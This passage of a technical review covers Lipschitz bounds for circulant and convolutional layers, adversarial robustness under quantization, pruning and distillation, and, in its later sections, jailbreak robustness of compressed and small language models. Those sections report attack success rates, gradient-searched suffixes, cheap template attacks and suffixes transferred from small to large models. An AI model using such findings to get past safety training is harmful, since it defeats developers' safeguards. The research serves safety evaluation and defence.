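Training can still concentrate the singular values of a circulant matrix, which are already somewhat uneven under random starting weights. If the entries of $c$ are independent normal draws, the largest singular value at width 1,024 is typically about 2.6 times the root mean square of the singular values, compared with about 2 for a dense random matrix. Margaryan and Hamelryck proved that if random Fourier factors all have the same variance, the spectral norm at this width exceeds 4.8 times their standard deviation with probability at most 1%. This result assumes random weights before training, so it does not cover trained weights.

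A circulant matrix's singular values are also easy to even out. Dividing each Fourier factor of $\mathrm{circ}(1, 2, 0, 0)$ by its magnitude and transforming back gives the first column (0.224, 0.947, −0.224, 0.053). The new matrix still stores four numbers, and all its singular values are 1. To keep singular values in a narrow band, the low-rank method CondLR has to maintain two sets of perpendicular columns.

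### What a diagonal factor changes

A diagonal matrix stretches each position separately, so its spectral norm is its largest entry in absolute value. For a diagonal-circulant layer, multiplying the two norms gives an upper bound:

$$\|\mathrm{diag}(d)\,\mathrm{circ}(c)\|_2 \le \max_i |d_i| \cdot \max_k |\hat c_k|.$$

The bound is exact if all the diagonal entries have the same absolute value, as they do at the start of training, when each is +1 or −1. Once training changes them, the bound can be too high. For example, take $d = (2, 0, 0, 0)$ and the rank-1 matrix from the table. Both have norm 2, so the bound is 4, but their product has a single row of ones and its norm is 2. The singular values of the product are no longer the magnitudes of Fourier factors, because multiplying a wave by an uneven diagonal produces a mixture of waves.

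Power iteration can estimate the true norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose and measuring how much the vector grows. With the FFT, each round takes only about $n \log n$ steps for a diagonal-circulant layer. But the estimate approaches the norm from below, so it can't support a certified radius, which requires an upper bound.

Depth is a bigger problem because the Lipschitz bound multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers. In the twenty-layer network for flattened CIFAR-10 images, the entries of $c$ start with variance $2/n$, which gives each layer a spectral norm of about 4. The bound for the whole network is then $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, even though the starting weights keep the size of a typical signal constant. A dense network of the same width and depth would start with a bound of about a billion. Knowing each layer's exact norm is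 of little use for certification unless training also keeps the norms close to 1.

### From circulant to convolutional layers

A convolutional layer is circulant only if its kernel wraps around the edges of the image. Most networks instead pad the image with zeros, which gives a Toeplitz matrix. In one dimension, sliding the kernel (1, 2) over four inputs gives

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

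which is $\mathrm{circ}(1, 2, 0, 0)$ without the 2 in the corner. No simple formula gives the singular values of a Toeplitz matrix, but an upper bound on the largest is easy to find. If $a_h$ is the number on diagonal $h$, then

$$\|T\|_2 \le \max_{\omega} \Big|\sum_h a_h e^{ih\omega}\Big|,$$

where $\omega$ runs over all frequencies from 0 to $2\pi$, not only those of the $n$ waves. The reason is that $T$ is a block of a larger circulant matrix, and cutting out a block can't raise the norm. Here the bound is 3 and the true norm is 2.83. With more inputs, the true norm approaches 3.

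Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2020), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, extended this idea to images, and Araujo develops it in his thesis under the name LipBound. Each pair of an input channel $j$ and an output channel $i$ has its own small kernel, and $f_{ij}(\omega_1, \omega_2)$ is the two-dimensional version of the sum above for that kernel. The spectral norm of the layer's full matrix $M$ then satisfies

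$$\|M\|_2 \le \sqrt{\sum_i \max_{\omega_1, \omega_2} \sum_j |f_{ij}(\omega_1, \omega_2)|^2}.$$

The calculation uses only the kernels, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the image. For a 224-by-224 image with 64 channels in and out, $M$ itself would have more than three million rows.

Finding the exact maximum over all frequencies is hard in general, so Araujo evaluates the sum on a 10-by-10 grid of frequencies. He compared this with other methods on 20 kernels from a trained network, using a slower, very accurate method as the reference. A ratio of 1 means a perfect estimate:

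| Method | Ratio, 1 input channel | Time | Ratio, 32 input channels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipBound on the grid | 0.992 | 0.49 ms | 0.984 | 0.63 ms |
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | 0.973 | 4.30 ms | 0.972 | 4.93 ms |
| Norm of the reshaped kernel | 1.293 | 1.90 ms | 1.441 | 1.90 ms |
| Norm for circular padding | 0.431 | 1,088 ms | 0.666 | 1,729 ms |

LipBound is the most accurate and the fastest. On whole networks, it was 4 to 12 times as fast as power iteration. On ResNet-50, for example, it took 61 milliseconds, while power iteration took 468.

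However, an average ratio below 1 means that the grid value is sometimes lower than the true norm, because the maximum can lie between grid points. For a 3-by-3 kernel, the theory Araujo cites requires multiplying the grid value by 1.25 to guarantee an upper bound. A 100-by-100 grid would need a factor of only about 1.02. Without this correction, the grid value is good enough for a training penalty but not for a certificate.

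The figures for circular padding look wrong. Araujo attributes them to the wrap-around at the edges, but some other difference in the calculation must explain a ratio of 0.431. In this test, LipBound on a 10-by-10 grid is the exact norm for circular padding on a 10-by-10 image, and it came within 2% of the reference. Larger images should bring the two kinds of padding even closer together.

The test kernels also seem to have had only one output channel each, which is the easiest case for LipBound. With many output channels, the formula adds separate maxima, so the bound can be much too high. For a 1-by-1 kernel, which only mixes channels, $f_{ij}$ is just the weight between the two channels, and LipBound equals the Frobenius norm of the mixing matrix, which can't distinguish evenly spread singular values from concentrated ones. For the 64-channel identity matrix, LipBound gives 8, but the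 true norm is 1.

### Training with LipBound as a penalty

Araujo combined adversarial training with a penalty on the layers' norms. The training loss is

$$L(\text{attacked images}) + C_1 \cdot (\text{size of the weights}) + C_2 \sum_l \log \mathrm{LipBound}(K_l),$$

where $K_l$ is the set of kernels in layer $l$. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the bounds, so the penalty pushes down an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. It leaves out the final dense layer.

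He trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255 and several restarts, using 200 steps on the CIFAR datasets and 30 on ImageNet. The $\ell_2$ attack is a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with a fixed budget of 0.8 on the CIFAR datasets and 3 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
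|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.4% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with a power-iteration penalty | 78.8% | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10, with LipBound | 80.8% | 45.7% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 59.1% | 19.9% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with LipBound | 55.2% | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 50.9% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| ImageNet, with LipBound | 51.9% | 12.3% | 12.9% |

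The penalty helps much more against the $\ell_2$ attack than against the $\ell_\infty$ attack. This makes sense because the spectral norm measures stretch in $\ell_2$, and adversarial training had already trained the networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised $\ell_\infty$ robustness by 3.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. On ImageNet, it also improved clean accuracy, but by only one point.

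LipBound also beat the power-iteration penalty on CIFAR-10, though the difference in $\ell_2$ robustness is about the size of the variation between runs. Accuracy in estimating the norm is unlikely to explain the difference, since power iteration was off by less than 3%. LipBound may push the weights toward different values, because it adds up contributions from every output channel, while the spectral norm depends only on the direction the layer amplifies most.

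Araujo didn't use AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than reported. The gains are also small compared with those from adding synthetic training images. The same architecture reached 63.4% on RobustBench when trained with such images.

The thesis tests its diagonal-circulant networks only for accuracy on unaltered data, not against adversarial attacks. All its experiments with LipBound use ordinary convolutional networks. One of these, WideResNet-28-10, has about 36 million parameters, 180 times as many as the twenty-layer diagonal-circulant network. The compact and robust networks in the thesis's title are therefore different networks, although the work on both uses the mathematics of Toeplitz matrices.

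### Upper bounds that can support a certificate

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, replaced power iteration with a method that approaches the norm from above. Gram iteration starts with $W^{(1)} = W$ and repeats

$$W^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)\top} W^{(t)}, \qquad \|W\|_2 \le \|W^{(t)}\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}.$$

Each step of Gram iteration squares the singular values, so the largest soon outweighs the rest and nearly equals the Frobenius norm. For the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), whose singular values are 6 and 2, Gram iteration gives 6.32, then 6.02, then 6.0001. Power iteration, starting from the vector (1, 0) and multiplying by the matrix once per round, gives 4.47, 5.73 and 5.97. Gram iteration therefore still gives an upper bound if stopped early, while power iteration can underestimate the norm. In tests on random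 zero-padded layers with up to 32 channels, power iteration still underestimated it after 100 rounds.

With circular padding, the Fourier transform splits the layer into one small channel-mixing matrix per frequency. The layer's norm is the largest norm among these matrices, and Gram iteration can run on all of them in parallel. This avoids LipBound's problem with many output channels.

For zero padding, Delattre and colleagues offer two routes. One runs Gram iteration directly on the kernels by convolving them with themselves. The other computes the bound for circular padding and multiplies it by a correction factor,

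$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{2^{-t}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2^t \lfloor k/2 \rfloor}{n},$$

for an $n$-by-$n$ image and a $k$-by-$k$ kernel. With $n = 224$, $k = 3$ and $t = 5$, the factor is 1.005. With $n = 32$ and $t = 4$ it is 1.044. Circular padding therefore gives a good estimate for ordinary convolutional layers, as long as the image is much larger than the kernel.

Delattre and colleagues then used Gram iteration to build layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the whole network also has a constant of at most 1. The obvious method is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. They object that this produces an ill-conditioned matrix, but dividing by a single number can't change the condition number. They instead multiply the weight matrix by a diagonal matrix computed from the weights, which rescales each column separately and can make the singular values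 more even. So a diagonal factor can also help control a layer's norm, if the weights determine its entries.

On CIFAR-10, the larger network had 73.4% clean accuracy. It was provably correct on 64.6% of the images under $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.141, and on 20.2% under changes of up to 1. An earlier, looser rescaling gave 72.4%, 63.7% and 19.9% in the same network, so the tighter bound added at most one percentage point to each figure. On CIFAR-100, the larger network had 47.5% clean accuracy and was provably correct on 36.5% of the images under changes of up to 0.141. These networks were not designed to be compact either.

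### Bounds for circulant classifier heads

The only Lipschitz comparison between a compact circulant model and a dense one comes from Margaryan and Hamelryck, and it covers just the last layers of a network. It uses the small classifiers, called heads, that they trained on a frozen network's 2,048 features for each CIFAR-10 picture. For each head they computed the certified radius

$$r = \frac{\max(m, 0)}{2\hat L},$$

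where $m$ is the margin of the correct label's score over its nearest rival and $\hat L$ is the product of the layers' spectral norms. This is the same idea as the rule from Tsuzuku and colleagues, but with 2 in place of √2, so the radii are about 30% smaller than they need to be.

| | Dense head | Circulant head |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 65,856 | 22,528 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Lipschitz bound | about 5,200 | about 200 |

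The circulant head's bound is about 26 times smaller. Smaller scores alone could lower the bound without making the head more robust, but the certified radii, which take the margin into account, were also larger. The circulant structure may not be the whole reason, though. The training method draws weights at random around their trained averages and models the two heads' weights differently, which could affect their norms.

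These radii also apply to changes in the 2,048 features, not in the image. An attacker alters pixels, and the frozen network may magnify a tiny alteration into a large change in features. Margaryan and Hamelryck call the bounds "geometric diagnostics (not robustness guarantees)", and they didn't test any of their models against attacks.

Their vision transformer with circulant projections has no Lipschitz bound, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs and the product formula therefore doesn't cover it. They measured how sharply the transformer's loss curves when its weights change. With circulant matrices, the curvature was much lower around the attention projections but higher over all the weights. Neither result shows how the model responds to altered images.

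The same design can also produce concentrated layers. In one series of tests, the circulant head kept only its lowest frequencies, with all other Fourier factors set to zero. With 64 of the 1,025 independent factors left, the circulant matrix has rank at most 127 instead of 2,048, but accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 96.4%. Changes to the head's input along the removed directions don't affect its output, so an attacker can ignore them.

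### Known directions and shift invariance

Nobody seems to have published a direct attack on a diagonal-circulant network. The closest evidence, from convolutional networks, suggests that the structure that makes norms easy to compute can also help an attacker.

A circulant layer stretches its input most along one of the Fourier waves, whatever the layer's weights. In a stack of circulant layers without diagonals or activations, all layers share these waves, so a frequency that every layer amplifies grows with each layer. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, showed that the same holds for linear convolutional layers with circular padding, and based an attack on it. The attacker adds a single wave to every image and tries different frequencies until the network's predictions change. The attacker needs only the predicted labels, not the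 weights or scores.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 10/255, the most effective wave changed the predictions for 51% to 82% of images, depending on the network. Random noise of the same size changed 5% to 8%. A dense network with two hidden layers had no such weak frequencies on most datasets. Because the networks were trained in the ordinary way and nonlinear layers disturb the simple theory, Tsuzuku and Sato could find the weak frequencies only by testing. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to find sensitive directions in a dense network as well, so the known waves mainly help attackers who don't have the weights. A trained diagonal mixes frequencies, so diagonal-circulant networks may be less exposed to this attack than purely circulant ones, but they lose the exact norm.

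A second concern is shift invariance, which means that a network gives the same answer when an image is shifted, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proved in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a linear classifier with this property can use only the average brightness of an image. Suppose one class is a white dot on a grey background and the other is a black dot on the same background. An ordinary linear classifier can separate the two images with a margin of 2, but a shift-invariant one has a margin of $2/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ pixels, or 0.07 for a 28 by 28 image. The rank-1 circulant matrix in the first table has the same weakness because it also keeps only the average.

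Singla and colleagues tested how shift invariance affects robustness on MNIST by varying the circular padding of a network with a single convolutional layer and kernels as large as the image. Without padding, the layer is an ordinary dense one, and the network classified a shifted digit the same way as the original 18% of the time. With full padding, that rose to 98%. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks. On artificial data, the effect depended on how the data were constructed. When the data were random vectors at right angles to each other, fooling a shift-invariant network took an average change of 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a dense one. When the classes consisted of different frequencies, the shift-invariant network was more robust, at 0.272 compared with 0.129.

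A circulant layer isn't shift-invariant by itself, because shifting its input shifts its output. A network becomes invariant if it uses only circulant layers, with the same bias at every position, and then averages over all positions. Diagonal matrices with unequal entries break this symmetry, even if they contain only random signs. The result of Singla and colleagues is therefore a concern mainly for circulant networks that process pixels directly and have no diagonal matrices. In the vision transformer of Margaryan and Hamelryck, the circulant matrices shift features within a patch, not the image itself, so this argument doesn't apply.

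## How do quantization, distillation and the compression of language models affect robustness?

Quantization rounds each weight to fit in fewer bits. In a common 4-bit format, 64 neighbouring weights share a grid of 16 evenly spaced values, and each weight is rounded to the nearest one. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the grid has steps of 0.05, and a weight of 0.127 becomes 0.15. The group also stores its lowest grid value and step size at 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix takes 576 KiB in this format, compared with 4,096 KiB at 32 bits.

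A network can also round its activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. Unlike rounding the weights, which changes the network once, before any attack, this happens for every input, so it acts directly on the attacker's change to the input.

### Absorbing a change or amplifying it

Suppose a layer limits its activations to the range from 0 to 6 and stores them in two bits, so the possible values are 0, 2, 4 and 6. An attacker raises an activation by 0.4:

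| Clean value | Attacked value | After rounding | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.6 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 3.2 | 2 and 4 | 2 |

Suppose activations are rounded to the nearest multiple of 2, and a perturbation changes each one by 0.4. The change disappears if the original and perturbed values both round to 2, but grows to 2 if they lie on opposite sides of the boundary at 3. If activations were spread evenly over the range, one change in five would cross a boundary. The average change would still be 0.4, but the average squared change would rise from 0.16 to 0.8, making the perturbation larger in $\ell_2$. Rounding therefore reduces small changes only if most activations lie far from a boundary, for instance because many are close to zero.

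Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured how rounding activations affects adversarial perturbations in a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. After the first layer, rounding to 3 bits reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked activations for attack budgets up to about 3/255, but increased it for larger budgets. Earlier layers amplify this difference before it reaches deeper layers, so rounding there tends to increase it further.

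To prevent this, they added a penalty during training,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \left\|W_l^\top W_l - I\right\|^2,$$

which pulls the singular values of every layer towards 1. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255:

| Bits per activation | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8 / 39.3 | 95.9 / 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 / 30.2 | 95.8 / 51.8 |
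| 4 | 93.9 / 19.0 | 95.8 / 49.8 |
| 2 | 84.9 / 8.5 | 95.6 / 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 / 9.0 | 95.8 / 51.3 |

Without the penalty, rounding to 5 bits hardly affects clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by nine points. With the penalty, rounding does no harm and adds at most 2.7 points, but most of the gain comes from the penalty alone, which adds 9.8 points at full precision.

The gains are also much smaller under PGD. At the same budget, a network with the penalty and 1-bit activations had 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for the ordinary full-precision network. When both networks were trained on PGD examples, their accuracies were 50% and 44%. Without adversarial training, the method lowered accuracy from 64% to 50% under PGD attacks computed on another network, although Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improves resistance to transferred attacks.

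### How gradient masking misled early studies

A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Attackers usually avoid this problem by computing gradients as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. An attack without this substitution can make a low-bit network look robust when it isn't.

Other parts of a network can also hide the gradient. In 2018, Rakin and colleagues reported large gains from low-bit activations based on the tanh function, which is nearly flat for large inputs. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2-bit activations and PGD adversarial training, and added attacks computed on a separate network:

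| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2 bits, clipped ReLU | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The transferred attack did better than the direct one against the tanh network, a clear sign of gradient masking. With the clipped ReLU, that sign disappeared along with the gain in robustness. Lin and colleagues also criticize a 2017 study of networks with 1-bit weights and activations because its random rounding makes gradients unreliable.

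The review by Pavlitska and colleagues lists only six studies of quantization and robustness, one of which tested blur, noise and weather instead of attacks. It concludes that simple quantization can reduce or increase robustness, and that several studies found that it helped when combined with adversarial training. The studies are hard to compare because some rounded weights, others rounded activations, and others reduced both to a single bit. Their baselines also differ. The main positive result without adversarial training comes from a study that compared its networks with other compressed ones, which can show that one compression method is better than another but not that compression improves robustness.

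For pruning, the review finds that moderate compression can preserve or improve robustness, especially compared with a small network of the same size. Beyond a critical level, robustness falls before clean accuracy does. The two studies that reported gains from pruning without adversarial training both retrained their pruned networks, which Pavlitska and colleagues think explains part of the disagreement among studies. The type of pruning also matters. A study that removed single weights found that lottery tickets work under adversarial training, while one that removed whole filters found that they don't.

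### Attacks that transfer between versions

An attacker may have the full-precision network but want to fool the compressed copy on a device, or the other way round. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested this on two small convolutional networks that read a person's brain signals and identify which of four movements the person is imagining. They averaged results over nine people and three random seeds. For a network called EEGNet, they found:

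| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gradient similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 57.4% | 22.8% | 1 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 57.5% | 23.1% | 0.990 |
| 50% pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% | 0.921 |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.4% | 22.6% | 0.998 |

Moderate compression changed neither clean accuracy nor direct robustness by much. With 70% of the weights pruned, however, accuracy was 26.0% on clean inputs and 24.0% under attack. Accuracy under attack was slightly higher than the original network's, but only because the pruned network was close to guessing among four classes.

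To measure transfer, Rehman and Shafique divided the accuracy lost to a transferred attack by the accuracy lost to a direct one:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}.$$

An efficiency of 1 means that the transferred attack works as well as the direct one. Between the original and the 8-bit network, the efficiency was 0.994 in one direction and 0.997 in the other. Between the original and the half-pruned network, it was 0.963 for attacks computed on the original and 0.928 for attacks computed on the pruned one. The second network, ShallowConvNet, showed the same pattern, with values of about 0.90 after pruning. Pruning weakened transfer for all nine people in both directions, but at these efficiencies, an attacker who uses the wrong version loses only about one to two and a half percentage points.

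The last column of the table suggests why. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in each network, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|},$$

which is 1 if both networks are most sensitive in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so Rehman and Shafique also counted how often the signs agree. For example, (3, −1, 0.2) and (3, −1, −0.2) have a similarity of 0.99, although one sign in three differs. The mismatch matters little to an attacker because the loss barely depends on that entry. In EEGNet, 86% of signs agreed after half the weights were gone and 99% after 8-bit rounding. Across people, however, similarity did not reliably predict transfer, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

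Attacks transferred to the 8-bit network were no stronger than direct ones, so gradient masking doesn't explain these results. On a small NVIDIA computer, the real 8-bit networks made the same predictions as the simulated ones in 95 to 98% of cases. Rounding cut ShallowConvNet's running time by 26% but roughly doubled EEGNet's.

### Learning robustness from a larger network

Robust distillation trains a small student to match an adversarially trained teacher even when someone alters the student's input. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2020). In the notation of the ordinary distillation loss, with teacher probabilities $p$, student probabilities $q$, temperature $T$ and balance $\lambda$, their loss is equivalent to

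$$L = (1-\lambda)\left(-\log q_{\text{correct}}(x)\right) + \lambda\,T^2\left(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}(x)\,\log q_i^{(T)}(x+\delta)\right).$$

The teacher receives the clean image $x$, while the student receives $x+\delta$, where PGD chooses $\delta$ to make the student misclassify the image. Suppose the teacher scores cat, dog and truck at 4, 2 and 0, and the student gives the same scores on the clean image. If an attack changes the student's scores to 3, 3 and 0, its loss against the teacher at $T=2$ rises from 0.83 to 0.93. Training lowers that loss by making the student's scores change less under attack.

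Goldblum and colleagues found that students can inherit a lot of robustness even when trained only on clean images, but that training on attacked images works better. In a 2021 refinement, Zi and colleagues replaced the correct label with the teacher's probabilities throughout. Their ResNet-18 student reached about 83% clean and 51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% and 53% for a teacher with about four times as many parameters. The gain from distillation is modest, since the dense ResNet-18 in the adversarial pruning benchmark had 49.5% robust accuracy without a teacher. More data can help more than that, as an 11-million-parameter network on RobustBench reached 58.5% robust accuracy with 100 million synthetic images and no robust teacher.

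Defensive distillation is an older method, different from this one. It trained a network at a high temperature and ran it at the normal one, which made the scores very large and the gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner soon broke it with attacks that avoided the vanishing gradients.

### What robustness means for a language model

Someone attacking a chat model can write any prompt, not just a slightly changed version of an original input. The attack succeeds if the model gives harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers call such prompts jailbreaks and report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with according to a judge, usually another language model.

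Compression can raise a language model's attack success rate in two ways. The model may lose some of its safety training and so also answer plain harmful requests that it used to refuse. Or it may still refuse those requests but comply more often with crafted prompts, which is a loss of robustness. A badly damaged model can have a low attack success rate only because it no longer produces useful answers.

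### Quantized chat models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 12 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the 4-bit weights. GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by 68 points in Llama 3.2 1B and by 55 in Phi-2. These were plain requests, so the models had lost safety training. In another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, the refusal rate as scored by the judge never changed by more than 2.7 points.

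The safest method also differs by model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, asked two models 1,067 difficult safety questions. The table gives the share of safe answers:

| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
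| 4 bits, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2 bits, QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Five human experts confirmed that QUIK made almost no difference to Llama. They also found that 2-bit QuIP# raised the share of unsafe answers from 7.4% to 13.5% and the share of garbled or repetitive answers from 0.7% to 6.3%, so the 2-bit model had also lost general ability.

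Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated why such audits disagree. One test supplied the first few words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. Another used 400 jailbreak prompts and left the whole answer to the model. The table shows how default 4-bit rounding changed the share of compliant replies, in percentage points:

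| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. The automatic judge missed many harmful replies; with human labels, the Qwen2.5 increase is 19.4 points, though the margin of error is wide. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so its drop doesn't mean that it became better at recognizing harm.

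Quantization changes a model's weights from $W$ to $W + E$, where $E$ is the matrix of rounding errors. Kaya built other versions of each model with errors of the same size but a different pattern. Six versions with shuffled or random errors changed compliance by an average of only +0.4 points in Qwen2.5 and −1.1 in Llama. Reversing the errors, to give $W - E$, also reversed the estimated changes, to −3.0 points in Qwen2.5 and +3.7 in Llama, although neither is significant alone. Whether compliance rises or falls therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors and not just on their size. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the three shuffled versions alone lowered compliance by an average of nearly half as much as the actual quantization did.

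With half the rounding error, $W + \tfrac{1}{2}E$, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, but the probability it assigned to ordinary text barely changed. A developer who checks only general quality would probably miss the drop in compliance. Different builds of the same model can also behave differently. Kadadekar found that AWQ reduced Llama 3.2 3B's refusal of plain requests by 22.7 points, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ on jailbreak prompts.

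Small samples of prompts are unreliable too. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed no significant change in overall compliance, but the judge's verdict still changed for 3 to 10% of prompts, so a few changed answers are weak evidence of whether a model has become less safe.

Some quantization methods also retrain the model, and the text used for retraining can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that the choice of text had a large effect on safety, while one of these retraining methods reduced usefulness by less than 2%. The paper proposes a patch that restores safety training in the quantized model.

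### Pruned and distilled language models

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary pruning. The pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda use sample text to choose which weights to remove.

| Pruning | Jailbreak success | Average on five ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 71.2% |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 70.4% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 69.5% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 58.1% |
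| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 25.0% | 42.1% |
| Smallest weights, 50% | 5.7% | 24.6% |

Light pruning made little difference, but removing half the weights with SparseGPT more than doubled the success rate. The model in the last row looks safest only because it had stopped working, and it solved none of the programming or mathematics problems. The figures don't separate plain requests from crafted ones, so they don't show how much of the increase under SparseGPT came from lost safety training.

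Safety training may be easy to damage because it depends on few neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1 to 5% of neurons, chosen for their role in refusal, greatly weakened safety but hardly affected general ability. Ordinary pruning doesn't target those neurons, but it may still remove some of them. The paper's remedy is to prune the refusal neurons gradually and repeat the safety training, so that refusal comes to depend on more of the network.

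The evidence of lost safety training is clearer for distillation. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested students that had learned to reason from the large model DeepSeek-R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter student complied with 27% of plain harmful requests, and the 7-billion-parameter student complied with 51%. Two other 1.5-billion-parameter students from the same family of teachers had also trained on examples of reasoning about safety. Across twelve kinds of attack, the average success rates against these two were 6.7% and 1.6%, compared with 28.9% against the ordinary student of that size. A small student can therefore learn to refuse if its training data covers refusal. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, also reports that distillation may weaken safety.

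Wang and colleagues found that quantization slightly reduced attack success in Qwen2.5 models, by up to 15.9% with AWQ. They suggest that compressing activations filters out the features that attacks exploit. But AWQ and GPTQ round weights, not activations, so this explanation is doubtful. The attacks may instead have failed more often because the quantized models were worse at following complicated prompts.

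### Small and large language models

Across 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that size correlated only weakly with average attack success (0.11). More capable models were better at refusing plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to attacks that rely on complicated instructions or long conversations. Such attacks often failed on the smallest models because the models lost track of the attacker's goal.

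The 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 chat model complied with 76% of plain harmful requests, and the 12-billion-parameter version with 19%. Under an attack that evolves long written templates, the smaller model complied 66% of the time and the larger one 86%. The smaller model had weaker safety training, while the larger one was better at following the attacker's instructions.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured the computation that an attacker needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests. One attack uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to the prompt, and the other tries ready-made templates. Success rates are for up to ten attempts:

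| Parameters | Gradient attack | Trillion operations | Template attack | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

The gradient attack needs 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of the increase comes from running a model about 15 times bigger rather than from needing more attempts. Ten steps is very few for this kind of search, and a longer one might succeed more often. The templates, which need little computation, work almost equally well at every size. An attacker can also compute the added text on a small model and use it on a larger one, though less effectively. Text computed on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 15% of the time against Qwen3-8B.

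How a model is trained can affect its robustness more than its size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, after successive stages of training, none of which changed the number of parameters. Template attacks succeeded 50% of the time after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after training on people's preferences and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

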